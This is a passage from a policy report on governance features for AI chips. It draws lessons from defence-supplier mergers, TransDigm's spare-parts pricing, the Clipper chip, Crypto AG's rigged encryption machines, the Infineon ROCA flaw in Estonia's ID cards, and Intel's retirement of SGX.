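| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Most of the decline in the number of suppliers happened in less than a decade, and none of the ten kinds of weapon that the department counted had more suppliers in 2020 than in 1998.

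The industry was less concentrated than the fall from 51 to 5 suggests. Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, calculate that the five largest contractors received 21.7% of the Pentagon's contract spending in 1990 and 31.3% in 2000, so most of the money still went to other companies. Concentration was worst for a few products, mainly large weapons that take years to design.

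Spending patterns suggest that budget cuts contributed to the defence mergers, which people often blame on the government. Mergers averaged $10 billion to $11 billion a year when military spending was falling, but $4.5 billion a year during the nine years of growth after the attacks of September 2001. At a 1993 dinner known as the "last supper", Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry urged executives to combine their companies because budget cuts would endanger many of them. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) disputes the claim that the industry would not have consolidated without this policy. If budgets drove the mergers, the Pentagon could have slowed them but probably couldn't have kept all 51 companies in business.

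The Pentagon also knows little about mergers that are happening now. GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2023) reports that officials assessed about 40 of the roughly 400 deals a year from 2018 to 2022. They mostly looked at deals large enough to trigger an antitrust review, which at the time meant more than $111.4 million. The responsible office had two or three staff and generally didn't check whether the problems it predicted had occurred. By April 2025 it had drawn up a list of important suppliers and a guide to 18 kinds of risk, but it had not sent the list to the rest of the department. Its own review had found that it had too few staff even for the antitrust cases.

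### What the mergers did to contracts

A simple comparison of concentrated and competitive markets would be misleading, because a third factor could cause both concentration and uncompetitive buying. For example, if one company invents a much better radar, it will win more of the market, and the Pentagon may also stop holding competitions for radars.

Carril and Duggan therefore looked only at the change in concentration that came from four large mergers. Northrop bought Grumman in 1994, Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995, and in 1997 Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas and Raytheon acquired Hughes Aircraft and Texas Instruments' defence business. The economists sorted 4.3 million contract actions from 1985 to 2001 into 97 product markets and calculated the Herfindahl index for each. If two companies with market shares s₁ and s₂ merge and nothing else changes, the index rises by

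(s₁ + s₂)² − s₁² − s₂² = 2s₁s₂.

A merger raises concentration in a market sharply only if both companies were already strong there. The effect of the merger of Lockheed and Martin Marietta varied widely from market to market. The table measures concentration on a 10,000-point scale, on which TSMC's foundry market scores about 5,350.

| Market | Lockheed's share | Martin Marietta's share | Predicted rise in index | Actual rise the next year |
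|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0.02% | 20.68% | 1 | 60 |
| Guided missiles | 21.62% | 4.86% | 210 | 400 |
| Research and development | 10.56% | 8.95% | 189 | 300 |

If concentration itself affects how the Pentagon buys, its contracts for missiles and research should have changed more after 1995 than its contracts for weapons such as guns. Carril and Duggan found this pattern across all 97 markets and four mergers. A merger between two companies that each have 10% of a market adds 200 points to the concentration index. With an increase of that size, the share of money that the Pentagon awards without competition, or after receiving only one bid, rises by 6.8 percentage points from an average of 42%. The share in cost-plus contracts rises by 5.1 points from an average of 15.1%. Under a cost-plus contract the government reimburses the supplier's costs and adds a fee, so the government pays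 for any overrun, whereas the supplier pays for it under a fixed-price contract.

In 1998 Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman abandoned a merger that the Justice Department had challenged. If companies merged because they already expected the Pentagon to buy less competitively, the markets where these two overlapped should also have become less competitive. Carril and Duggan found no sign of this, which makes it more likely that the completed mergers caused the changes that followed them.

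Less competition and more cost-plus contracts could have raised costs, but none of the economists' three measures showed a clear rise.

- **Spending.** Total spending fell in the markets that the mergers affected most, by about 9% for a 200-point rise in the index. The estimate is only weakly significant, and the records show dollars but not quantities, so the Pentagon may simply have bought less.
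- **Changes after signing.** Officials modified fewer contracts in these markets and perhaps terminated fewer, although renegotiation is a common source of extra cost.
- **Major weapons.** Among 194 large programmes, 118 belonged to companies that merged. After a merger, the total cost of these programmes rose by only 1% to 2% relative to the others, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

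The result for major weapons doesn't rule out a substantial price rise. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 9% cheaper to 13% more expensive, and 13% of a $10 billion programme is $1.3 billion. The comparison would also miss a rise that affected every company, for example if less competition let companies that hadn't merged charge more too. Nobody measured quality either, and a contractor with fewer rivals could keep its price the same but do less testing.

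### Why a strong buyer might see this pattern

Carril and Duggan think the Pentagon's power as a buyer explains why costs didn't clearly rise. Sales to the US government make up about 70% of Lockheed Martin's revenue. A company that dependent can't easily replace the Pentagon, and if it overcharges for one missile it may lose the contract for the next. Large programmes also send regular cost reports to Congress, so an overrun can embarrass the supplier and even lead to cancellation.

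Officials can't hold a real auction with one bidder, and a company with no rivals can refuse to carry the risk of a fixed price. But a cost-plus contract requires the supplier to show what it spent. The Pentagon may therefore have lost some of its choice of suppliers while learning more about the remaining one's costs.

However, Carril and Duggan could not test this explanation directly. The merged companies may instead have become more efficient, with the savings offsetting higher profit margins and leaving total costs about the same. Telling the two explanations apart would require each product's production cost, which the contract records don't contain. They also suggest that a few giant contractors might find it easier to influence officials, but they had no data on this either.

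### TransDigm's spare parts

TransDigm has grown since 1993 by buying makers of specialised aircraft parts, and most of its sales come from products that only it supplies. Several companies usually compete to supply a part while an aircraft is being designed, but the aircraft maker then chooses one, which often remains the only source for decades, and this lock-in makes hold-up possible. TransDigm estimates that demand for a part can last 45 to 60 years, including the aircraft's production run and years of service.

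TransDigm sets prices according to what customers will pay. Theresa Hull, who led the audits for the Pentagon's Inspector General, told Federal News Network that if the Pentagon has only one source for a part that a weapon needs, the part is worth a great deal to the Pentagon even if it costs very little to make.

The DoD Office of Inspector General audited TransDigm twice, in *Review of Parts Purchased From TransDigm Group, Inc* (2019) and *Audit of the Business Model for TransDigm Group Inc* (2021). Both audits treated any profit above 15% of cost as excess. If a part costs $100 to make, the highest reasonable price is $115, so a price of $300 includes $185 of excess profit. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Request for Voluntary Refund* (2022) gives the total value of the contracts in the second audit.

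| | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts signed | January 2015 to January 2017 | January 2017 to June 2019 |
| Sample | 47 parts on 113 contracts | 107 parts on 153 contracts |
| Parts with excess profit | 46 | 105 |
| Excess profit | $16.1 million on sales of $26.2 million | At least $20.8 million on contracts worth $38.3 million |
| Requests for cost data that TransDigm refused | 15 of 16 | 24 of 26 |

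The Pentagon paid about 2.6 times the price auditors considered reasonable in the first sample and roughly 2.2 times in the second, where subtracting the excess leaves a reasonable price of about $17.5 million.

These figures don't show how much TransDigm overcharged the Pentagon in total. Members of Congress asked for the second audit to cover contracts of $200,000 to $250,000 and of $600,000 to $750,000, so the sample wasn't random. It covered about 7% of the $568.6 million in contracts that the Pentagon gave TransDigm over the period. More than half of that total came from contracts above $750,000, for which officials can usually demand cost data.

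TransDigm objected that auditors should have measured profit against revenue, as businesses normally do. A part that costs $1 and sells for $40 makes $39 either way, but that profit is 3,900% of cost and 97.5% of revenue. The auditors' choice of 15% as a reasonable profit matters more, because they took it from a rule for a type of research contract that wasn't in their sample. But even if 50% were reasonable, the excess in the second audit would still be about $15 million.

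Two of the company's other objections are harder to dismiss. It says the auditors ignored real business costs and did not compare the Pentagon's prices with commercial ones, which it says were higher for similar parts. If commercial prices were higher, TransDigm wasn't charging the Pentagon more than its other customers. But airlines also have to buy from TransDigm when no one else makes a part, so the commercial price doesn't prove that the market is competitive.

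### Why the buyers lacked cost data

Suppliers must normally provide certified cost data only for contracts above a legal threshold, which was $750,000 until July 2018 and then rose to $2 million. The Pentagon usually buys spare parts a few at a time, and more than 95% of its contracts with TransDigm fell below the threshold. Officials could ask for uncertified cost data, but they couldn't make the company provide it. Procurement rules also required them to try other methods before asking.

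Officials most often checked a proposed price by comparing it with the last one, which they did for 104 of the 153 contracts in the second audit. This check fails if the last price was already too high. In January 2018 an official approved the price of a quick-disconnect coupling because it matched the price from May 2017. The auditors later found an excess profit of almost 1,700% on the coupling.

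Competition did not always keep prices in check either. The DoD Office of Inspector General found in its first audit that some rival bidders planned to buy the part from TransDigm and resell it, so the Pentagon received several bids that all depended on one manufacturer's price. Officials sometimes needed the parts urgently, so refusing to buy could have left a weapon out of service.

TransDigm gave the auditors cost figures for 152 of the 153 contracts in the second audit, so the data evidently existed or could be compiled. In the first audit, the company refused every request for cost data except one that the law required it to meet. That request concerned the only contract with a reasonable profit, 11%. A single contract is weak evidence, but it suggests that cost data might have helped keep profits reasonable on the others.

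Prices also rose after TransDigm bought a supplier. The auditors had enough purchase records to compare prices for 46 parts, and 44 of them cost more the first time the Pentagon bought them after the takeover. For 31 of the 44, the price rose faster than it had before the takeover. The auditors didn't adjust for changes in materials or other costs, so the takeovers may not explain the whole difference.

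Their most dramatic example is also misleading. They divided the total rise in the price of one coupling by the number of years, which gave increases of 19.4% a year before the takeover and 219.5% a year afterwards. With compound growth, the usual way to express price increases, the rates are about 14% and 17%. The coupling did become about 58 times more expensive between 1991 and 2017, but its price had risen almost as fast under its previous owner. This suggests that having only one supplier mattered more here than TransDigm's ownership.

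The Pentagon had little recourse after it had paid. In January 2022 the Defense Logistics Agency sent TransDigm and its subsidiaries 31 letters asking for voluntary refunds. BNN Bloomberg's *Pentagon Contractor Accused of Overcharges Is Pursued by Lawmakers* later reported that the company had not yet refunded anything and that the department could not force it to. Pentagon officials had proposed two changes to the law, including one that would have required suppliers to provide uncertified cost data when other information wasn't enough, but Congress left both out of its defence bill for 2021. By then, the Inspector General's office had reported the same problem at several companies over more than two decades.

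The audits are consistent with the results of Carril and Duggan, who estimated how mergers changed costs. The auditors measured profit levels, and a small supplier can charge high prices for decades without a merger. Spare parts are also too small a share of military spending to show up clearly in the cost of major weapons.

TransDigm depended on the Pentagon much less than Lockheed Martin did. Direct sales to the Pentagon made up around 10% of revenue or less at 13 of the 19 TransDigm businesses in the second audit. Stein (2022), TransDigm's chief executive, told Congress that the company focused mainly on commercial aerospace. Indirect sales reduce this difference, since the whole defence market, including foreign governments and aircraft makers, provided 35% of the company's revenue in 2018. But the Pentagon didn't bargain for all those purchases together. It signed 5,113 contracts with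 TransDigm in two and a half years, most for less than $50,000.

### Rocket motors and supplier failures

Having few suppliers weakens the buyer's bargaining power, which can raise prices, and it also makes supply fragile. Solid rocket motors, for example, propel many missiles, but by 2022 mergers had left only two domestic makers, according to the Department of Defense. Three companies supplied 90% of the Pentagon's missiles, so a long stoppage at one motor maker could have delayed several kinds at once.

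Lockheed Martin tried to buy the rocket motor maker Aerojet Rocketdyne but gave up in February 2022 after the Federal Trade Commission sued to block the deal, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security’s—Not Competition’s—Sake*. Buying a supplier can let a company withhold an essential part from its rivals or charge them more for it. For AI chips, the equivalent would be a chip designer buying a company whose memory or security components its competitors also need.

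When a supplier disappears, the Pentagon can do without the product, pay a commercial company to keep making it, or build its own production, according to the department's review of metal castings and forgings. Doing without it may cause a mission to fail, and the other two options often cost more and provide less flexible capacity. Across the defence industry, the number of small businesses fell by more than 40% over a decade.

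In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat (2016) studied what happened to ordinary US companies when a major natural disaster hit one of their suppliers. The customers' sales growth fell by about 2 to 3 percentage points. The disaster was probably the cause, since a hurricane or flood has nothing to do with how well the customer is run. The losses were largest when the supplier made specialised products that the customer couldn't easily buy elsewhere. The customers' other suppliers lost sales too, presumably because a company that is missing one part needs fewer of the others.

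The average loss was only 2 to 3 points, but most large companies have many suppliers, and the disaster affected only one. An AI chip designer that relies on TSMC for all its processors would probably lose far more if TSMC's plants stopped. Its memory suppliers would lose sales too, since they can't sell memory for processors that aren't being made.

A natural disaster is a poor model for some of the failures that matter to governance. A company can resume deliveries after rebuilding a flooded factory, but it can't make a leaked signing key secret again. A stoppage at a chip plant also would not disable location checks on chips already in use. Barrot and Sauvagnat's results are therefore relevant to the supply of new chips with governance features, but provide little evidence about how those features would perform on existing chips.

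### What carries over to AI chips

Defence companies such as Lockheed Martin sell mainly to one government, whose buying power may have restrained costs after the defence mergers. A government would have much less buying power over chip makers such as Nvidia and TSMC, which have many commercial customers. The Pentagon is a tiny customer for chips, as the Trusted Foundry programme showed, and it reports that many large chip manufacturers are unwilling to adopt its security requirements.

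A chip supplier's many customers help limit the price of the chip itself, because a cloud company can buy a rival product or design its own, but they don't help much with governance features, which commercial customers may not want at all. A government could be the only customer for location reports and still be unimportant to the company that provides them. In that respect, its position would be more like buying from TransDigm than from Lockheed Martin.

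Even if a law made such features a condition of sale, the government would still need to know whether a maker's explanations for delays or flaws were true. The TransDigm audits suggest that the right to ask for evidence isn't enough. A chip law could require makers to give the regulator test results, firmware documentation and the reasons for any delay. The requirement could apply to sales of any size, because an exemption for small transactions covered almost all the contracts in TransDigm's case.

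Regulators could also make a similar mistake to judging a new price by an old one when they assess how long an update should take. If a chip maker persuades an agency that one update takes a year, the agency may allow a year for the next one too, because that has become normal. Independent engineers could instead estimate the time from the work involved, as the auditors estimated a reasonable price from the cost of making the part.

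Carril and Duggan's study is evidence that concentration weakens competition for government contracts, but it can't predict the size of the effect in a market as concentrated as chip manufacturing. The average market in their study, weighted by the number of contracts, scored 645 on the Herfindahl index. Moving from there to the foundry market's 5,350 would, on their estimate, raise the share of spending without real competition by 160 percentage points, which is impossible.

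Chip buyers also have one advantage over buyers of aircraft parts, because data centres replace AI chips after several years, while an aircraft may need the same coupling for half a century. Each new generation of chips gives a government another chance to choose a supplier or change the terms, provided its rules don't assume that the next chip will come from the same company.

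## Clipper and Crypto AG, two government ventures in encryption hardware

A government can work through a supplier, and the supplier's other customers then have to trust both of them. In 1993 the United States openly promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted data with keys the government could recover, and hardly anyone bought it. Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, sold to more than 120 countries while, for much of that time, American and West German intelligence secretly owned it.

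### How Clipper worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls, and US officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Blaze (2011), who was involved as an employee of AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recounts what followed in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. The NSA hurriedly designed an encryption scheme that let the government listen in, and officials persuaded AT&T to build it into the device. In return, the government promised to buy a significant number of the new devices, which cost more than $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the original models.

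The government announced the chip in April 1993 and licensed one company, Mykotronx, to make it. Its cipher, Skipjack, was an NSA design that the agency kept secret. The system was called key escrow, because the government held copies of the keys:

1. Each chip has a serial number and its own secret unit key. Two government agencies each hold a share of that key. Comparing the shares bit by bit, and writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ, produces the key. Neither share is any use alone.
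2. At the start of a call, the two devices agree on a session key that encrypts only that call. The chip encrypts the session key with its unit key and sends the result, with its serial number, in a 128-bit field ahead of the conversation.
3. The chip at the other end refuses to decrypt the call until it has received a valid field.
4. Police with a warrant intercept the field and open it with a key common to all the chips. They give the serial number to the two agencies, combine the shares, recover the session key and listen to the call.

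The weak point was the check in step 3. The field held a 32-bit serial number, an 80-bit encrypted session key and a 16-bit checksum, a short code for testing whether the field is genuine. The receiving chip could test only the checksum, because it didn't know the other chip's unit key. A random field therefore had a 1 in 65,536 (2¹⁶) chance of passing. In 1994 Blaze showed that a user could try random fields until one passed and send that one. The user would get the full strength of the cipher while the police recovered a useless key.

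Blaze found this using only the standard interface of an NSA card that contained a related chip. Keeping the design secret had prevented independent researchers from checking it before the announcement, but had not protected it from an outsider with a computer. A location check on an AI chip would face the same kind of opponent, the chip's owner.

Some AT&T executives could not understand why an employee would publish flaws in technology the company was selling, but managers at Bell Laboratories defended him. A regulator that relied on a chip maker's engineers to report flaws could not count on managers to defend those engineers.

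### Why buyers refused it

Buying Clipper was voluntary, and Americans could legally use any encryption they liked. But the law treated encryption products as munitions, so manufacturers needed a State Department licence to export them. The government offered to let companies export strong encryption freely if it included key escrow. CNAS later proposed the same kind of bargain for AI chips.

Researchers asked why criminals would use a system that the government had announced it could decrypt, and how the government would protect its database of keys. Foreign customers had another reason to refuse it. Splitting each key between two agencies gave Americans some protection if one agency went rogue, but both agencies were American, so the split did not protect a foreign ministry from the United States. Manufacturers in other countries could also sell phones without escrow. The guarantee processor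 that Petrie and colleagues propose for AI chips would avoid part of this problem, because several governments would have to sign each update.

AT&T was the only company to build a full product around key escrow. The US Department of Justice was the only significant buyer of phones with the Clipper chip, which was defunct by 1996. The government tried again with similar schemes under the name "key recovery", but by the end of the decade it had given up and relaxed the export rules.

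Clipper failed partly because of distrust, but also because it required a special chip, which cost about $26 once programmed, when software was making encryption almost free. Blaze thinks the market would never have accepted the chip, even if the government had earned people's trust and fixed the technical flaws. We therefore can't tell from Clipper how many customers distrust alone would have driven away.

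AI chips with governance features would probably sell much better than Clipper did, because no software can replace the chip and a location check adds little to its price. The comparison with Clipper would be closer if buyers could choose between equivalent chips with and without the feature.

### Crypto AG's hidden owners

Boris Hagelin, the founder of Crypto AG, supplied the US Army with a portable encryption machine during the Second World War. In 1951, over dinner in Washington, he agreed with the American codebreaker William Friedman to sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved. Miller (2020) reconstructed the rest of the story for the Washington Post in *The intelligence coup of the century*, mainly from an internal CIA history and a parallel account by the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service.

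The CIA began paying Hagelin an annual retainer in 1960, and in 1967 Crypto AG released a machine whose inner workings the NSA had designed. In 1970 the CIA and the BND bought the company for about $5.75 million, splitting the cost equally. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the agencies' identities behind shell companies and shares that required no owner's name. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement.

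Customers thought Crypto AG was an independent company in a neutral country. It made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for the rest. A rigged machine appeared to encrypt messages with an endless stream of random characters, but the stream repeated often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. The company's owners required such flaws to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and easy to pass off as human error. At times, including in the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded had been encrypted on the company's machines.

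Several customers became suspicious. Argentina concluded that its machines had helped Britain in the 1982 Falklands War, so the company sent its scientific adviser, who was secretly working for the owners. He blamed an outdated speech scrambler, and Argentina kept buying. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, who didn't know the machines were rigged. After his release he voiced his suspicions to the Swiss press, and at least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts. But Iran resumed its purchases almost immediately.

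The BND feared exposure and sold its half of Crypto AG to the CIA for $17 million in 1993. By the mid-1990s the company would have gone bankrupt without American money, but the CIA kept it until 2018 to spy on its customers. IBM had no such reason to keep its loss-making chip plants for the Pentagon. A supplier with a hidden owner may therefore be more dependable than an ordinary company.

The arrangement became public in February 2020, when the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported on the documents. American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were genuine. The people who wrote them had reason to exaggerate the operation's success, so the figures about its value may be inflated, but a Swiss inquiry confirmed the ownership.

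### What the Swiss inquiry found

The GPDel, the parliamentary committee that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services, questioned 32 current and former federal officials for its report *Fall Crypto AG* (2020). It found that Swiss foreign intelligence had known since autumn 1993 that foreign services owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. Later, with American consent, Swiss foreign intelligence gained lasting access to the technical details and used them to read foreign messages itself. The committee concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what the company did.

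The committee considered the cooperation legal but criticised the service for hiding it from elected politicians. No defence minister learned of it until August 2019. In 1994 and 1995 the federal police investigated who owned the company and gave up without an answer, although the head of foreign intelligence already knew. A minister who promises that the country's chip maker has added nothing secret may therefore sincerely believe it and still be wrong.

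The committee found no evidence that Crypto AG had ever sold weak machines to Swiss authorities, who could inspect the devices they bought and influence their design. But another Swiss company had sold insecure devices to the government and to two large corporations. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a partial English translation with commentary, notes that SRF identified the company as Omnisec. According to Miller, the CIA had also secretly bought a second encryption company and supported a third. A customer who left Crypto AG for a competitor might therefore have gained nothing. Similarly, a foreign government worried about Washington would not be much safer buying AI chips from AMD or Google instead of Nvidia, since all three are American.

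The committee concluded that Switzerland should buy no encryption from foreign suppliers. In its reply, *Fall Crypto AG* (2021), the Swiss Federal Council agreed to follow this advice only as far as possible. All the products the government then used to encrypt its internal and confidential information came from foreign suppliers, and it had no way to inspect Apple's iPhones. Only one company under Swiss control still offered encryption products. Relying on it would create a monopoly, and no contract could stop its owners from selling it to a foreign buyer. A government that insists on a supplier it can control may therefore end up with only one, as the Pentagon did with IBM.

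The affair also put that supply at risk. In December 2019 Switzerland withdrew the general export licences of Crypto AG's successor companies, and from June 2020 until the end of the year it held up their individual applications. The defence ministry could not say how the bankruptcy of one of these companies would affect the army. A similar scandal at an AI chip maker could interrupt a governance scheme even if every chip worked properly.

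Few foreign governments complained to Switzerland after the revelations, and the Federal Council denied that its credibility had suffered. This is some evidence that exposure harms the host country less than one might expect, though governments that had bought rigged machines for decades had little reason to publicize it.

### Why a foreign government might doubt a governance chip

Potential buyers knew about the government's access to Clipper and avoided it, while Crypto AG's customers didn't know their machines were compromised, and that operation lasted 48 years. Crypto AG had a good reputation and gave its customers assurances, so a foreign buyer can reasonably conclude that neither proves much about a supplier.

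These two cases can't show how common hidden control is. Both are well known because they went wrong or leaked, while successful operations may remain secret. There must be many security suppliers that no government has interfered with, and nobody writes histories of those. Nvidia is also a publicly traded company with far more to lose than Crypto AG, which had a few hundred employees. But a buyer may have good reason to avoid a chip even if hidden control is unlikely.

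Suppose a foreign government would lose 100 if the supplier's government ever used a hidden function in a chip. The buyer puts the chance that the function exists and would be used at 5%, so its expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5. If an equivalent chip from a supplier it trusts costs 3 more, the buyer should choose that one. If the only alternative is so much worse that using it would mean a loss of 20, the buyer should accept the risk. This may partly explain why Iran kept buying machines that it suspected.

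The countries with the best alternatives are therefore the most likely to leave, and they may be the ones that a governance scheme most needs to cover. The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG, because they suspected it had links to the West. China now has its own AI chips, and in 2025 its regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. A country with no domestic chip industry might have the same doubts and buy from Nvidia anyway.

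Allies also have reason to doubt American assurances. The CIA was willing to spy on NATO members such as Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy, and the BND repeatedly objected to the CIA's treatment of allies. Plans that rely on friendly countries to put governance features in every chip should not assume those countries will accept such assurances without evidence.

However, a location check gives a government much less access than Clipper or Crypto AG did, because it reveals nothing about the data the chip is processing. Crypto AG's customers also transmitted their weakly encrypted messages themselves, so the NSA only had to intercept them, whereas a rigged AI chip would have to send data out of the data centre over a connection the owner can monitor or block. An off switch is harder to rule out, because it might need only a short signal from outside, or none if the chip stops working when its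 licence expires. Buyers therefore have more reason to worry about expiring licences and the maker's power to sign new firmware than about the location check.

### How far inspection can reduce the doubt

Supporters of on-chip governance can reply that buyers do not have to trust a supplier if they can read the design and examine the product. The Crypto AG case supports this, and it also shows that access to the design matters more than tests of a machine's output. Two engineers at the company studied how one model worked and became convinced that they could break its code by comparing only 100 encrypted characters with the original text. A customer who ran the usual statistical tests would have seen nothing wrong.

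Publishing designs would give every buyer some of the access that those engineers had. The Federal Council saw practically no advantage in proprietary Swiss encryption over open-source products, because either way someone has to check that the manufacturer implemented the design properly.

But inspectors also have to check the units that customers receive. One of the two engineers, Mengia Caflisch, designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it could not read the messages. It went into 50 HC-740 machines before executives noticed and restored the weak algorithm for the rest. An inspector who had examined one of the 50 would have approved the model, and customers would then have received weak machines with the same name. Random sampling of finished chips, as Aarne and Petrie propose, is a better defence than approving a sample chosen by the maker. Buyers would also need to check each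 firmware update, since an update could change a chip that had already passed.

The Swiss committee was pessimistic about inspecting foreign products. It thought Switzerland could ensure secure encryption only if the supplier developed and made its devices there, and that the country had almost no influence over whether foreign suppliers were trustworthy. Most governments would be in the same position with Nvidia. An AI chip would also be harder to inspect than an encryption machine from the 1980s, because it is vastly more complicated.

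Even so, an imperfect inspection might be enough to change a buyer's decision. Suppose that inspectors would find a hidden function half the time if there were one, and would never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the buyer's 5% estimate falls to

(0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95) = 2.6%.

The expected loss falls from 5 to 2.6, below the switching cost of 3, so the buyer should now choose the inspected chip.

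## Shared flaws in security chips

Inspectors can look for functions hidden in a security chip on purpose, but a chip can also fail because its maker made a mistake or stopped supporting it. When millions of devices use one maker's design, either problem affects all of them. In 2017, researchers revealed a flaw in chips from the German company Infineon that had weakened identity cards and computers around the world. Intel has been withdrawing SGX, its older enclave technology, first from consumer processors and now from its server line.

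### Estonia's identity cards

Infineon's security chips store secret keys in passports, access cards and the trusted platform modules that serve as the root of trust in many computers. Many of these are RSA keys, which have a public half that anyone may know and a private half that must stay secret. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys et al., 2017) showed that a software library on Infineon's chips generated RSA keys whose private half an attacker could calculate without access to the device. The computing would have cost $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key. That is too expensive for robbing ordinary people, but a state could easily afford it to sign documents as a particular official.

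The library had been in certified products since at least 2012. Ansper (2017) explained in a presentation on the affair that certification only confirms that a product performs certain functions as specified. When examiners certified the chip, nobody knew that its key generation method was weak. Nemec and colleagues found the problem by statistically analysing many keys from finished cards, without taking a chip apart. A government that certified an AI chip's root of trust would get the same limited assurance as Infineon's customers, so it would still need outsiders to test real devices.

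*The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, 2017) estimates that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices, while *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (Estonian Information System Authority, 2018) gives a figure of at least 1 billion chips. Both could be right, since the first figure is a minimum. The chips were in identity documents from at least ten countries besides Estonia, including Spain, Taiwan and Brazil, and in computers from Lenovo, HP, Toshiba and Fujitsu.

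Estonia was unusually exposed because the flaw affected about 800,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people, and close to 5,000 public and private services relied on the card for logging in and signing documents. The dates below come mostly from the authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), and the final count comes from *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018), also by the authority.

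| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early February 2017 | The researchers tell Infineon |
| 30 August 2017 | The researchers tell Estonia |
| 16 October 2017 | The researchers announce the flaw publicly |
| 25 October 2017 | Estonia releases a software update for the cards |
| 3 November 2017 | The police suspend the certificates of 760,000 cards |
| 8 December 2017 | Holders have updated 327,000 cards |
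| End of March 2018 | Holders have updated 494,000 cards, 95% of those in electronic use |
| 1 April 2018 | Estonia has revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 others |

Estonia therefore had an update eight weeks after learning of the flaw, and needed another five months to install it on nearly all the cards that mattered. The authority knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw. It spent about €1.1 million on the response, according to ERR News' *ID card crisis cost Information System Authority €1 million*, and the police demanded €20 million from the card manufacturer, Gemalto.

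Infineon had known about the flaw for almost seven months when Estonia found out, and the Estonian authority concluded that the vendors' notifications had failed. It also said that governments can't fully solve problems in a technology "they are merely a customer of".

Estonia recovered quickly because of choices it had made earlier. Holders could update a card from any computer with a card reader. The police could suspend certificates and restore them later, whereas other countries had to revoke theirs. Most importantly, the cards already contained a second signature method, elliptic curves, which the flaw did not affect. *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, by Cybernetica, a firm that worked on the repair, explains that the engineers quickly chose to switch to this method, mainly because they had few alternatives. The paper says they spent most of their time building and testing the software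 and preparing other people's systems to accept the new keys. About 160,000 people could also use a phone-based identity service that didn't depend on the card.

A similar flaw in an AI chip would probably be harder to repair. Nvidia burns the H100's identity key into fuses that nobody can change, so a mistake in how the factory generated those keys would last as long as the chips. Nvidia might be able to have each chip create a new key by another method, but it would then need another way to tell genuine chips from imitations. Estonians who couldn't update their cards at home could take them to a police service point. They also wanted the update, because without it they lost access to their bank and their doctor, whereas a smuggler has no reason to install an update that makes a location check work again.

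### Intel's withdrawal of SGX

Intel introduced SGX on consumer processors in 2015, and the film industry soon required it for playing copy-protected 4K Blu-ray discs on a computer. Intel then dropped it, so people who bought newer computers could no longer play the discs on them. Hackaday's *SGX Deprecation Prevents PC Playback Of 4K Blu-ray Discs* found the change on page 51 of the data sheet for the twelfth generation of Core processors, but ASUS's *Which Intel Platforms Can Be Used to Play Ultra HD Blue-Ray Discs?* dates it to the eleventh. Researchers had found many vulnerabilities in SGX before Intel dropped it, which may have influenced the decision.

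A customer posting as Virgil2019 on Intel's support forum noticed that SGX was missing and asked whether the company would drop it altogether. An Intel employee replied that he couldn't comment on future roadmaps but that server processors still supported it. News came in October 2026 that Intel would also phase SGX out of its server processors after the Diamond Rapids generation of Xeon (Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*). Its replacement is TDX, a newer enclave that protects a whole virtual machine. Antipov (2026) reports in *Конец эпохи SGX* that Intel promises security updates for SGX until the early 2030s.

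Attestation also depended on suppliers' decisions. On 2 April 2025 Intel shut down the online service that checked reports from SGX enclaves using an older signature scheme, and told users to move to one of two alternatives, both from Intel. Chips that supported only the older scheme still worked, but the service no longer checked their attestations. Intel also planned to retire two versions of a related certificate service in October 2025, then gave customers six more months (Scott_R_Intel, in *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*), a decision it made alone.

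Intel had already dropped the older scheme from its newer server chips, explaining that data-centre customers preferred a method that gave them more control and relied less on Intel's infrastructure. When a supplier withdraws a scheme, customers can therefore also become less dependent on that supplier, if enough of them ask for an alternative.

Like IBM, Intel broke no promise. It had added SGX voluntarily, gave notice, and offered replacements. A legal mandate would make such a withdrawal much harder, so the episode mainly shows a risk of voluntary schemes. But even under a mandate, a maker could replace one mechanism with another that also satisfied the law. If a regulator's rules named the old mechanism, the regulator would have to rewrite them, test new verification software, and get its allies to do the same, on the maker's timetable.

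### What laboratories found in 2025 and 2026

Enclaves are supposed to keep data secret and correct, and to accurately report what is running. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed failures of all three in the newer products meant to succeed SGX.

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere published TEE.fail, an attack that broke the secrecy of current servers from both Intel and AMD. Two earlier attacks that year had worked only on an older type of memory. Nvidia's GPU enclave depends on Intel's or AMD's, so TEE.fail "also breaks GPU attestation", as the researchers told SecurityWeek. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs release their session keys only once the whole chain of attestation reports has been verified (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*), but that check is unreliable if the processor maker's part of the chain is compromised.

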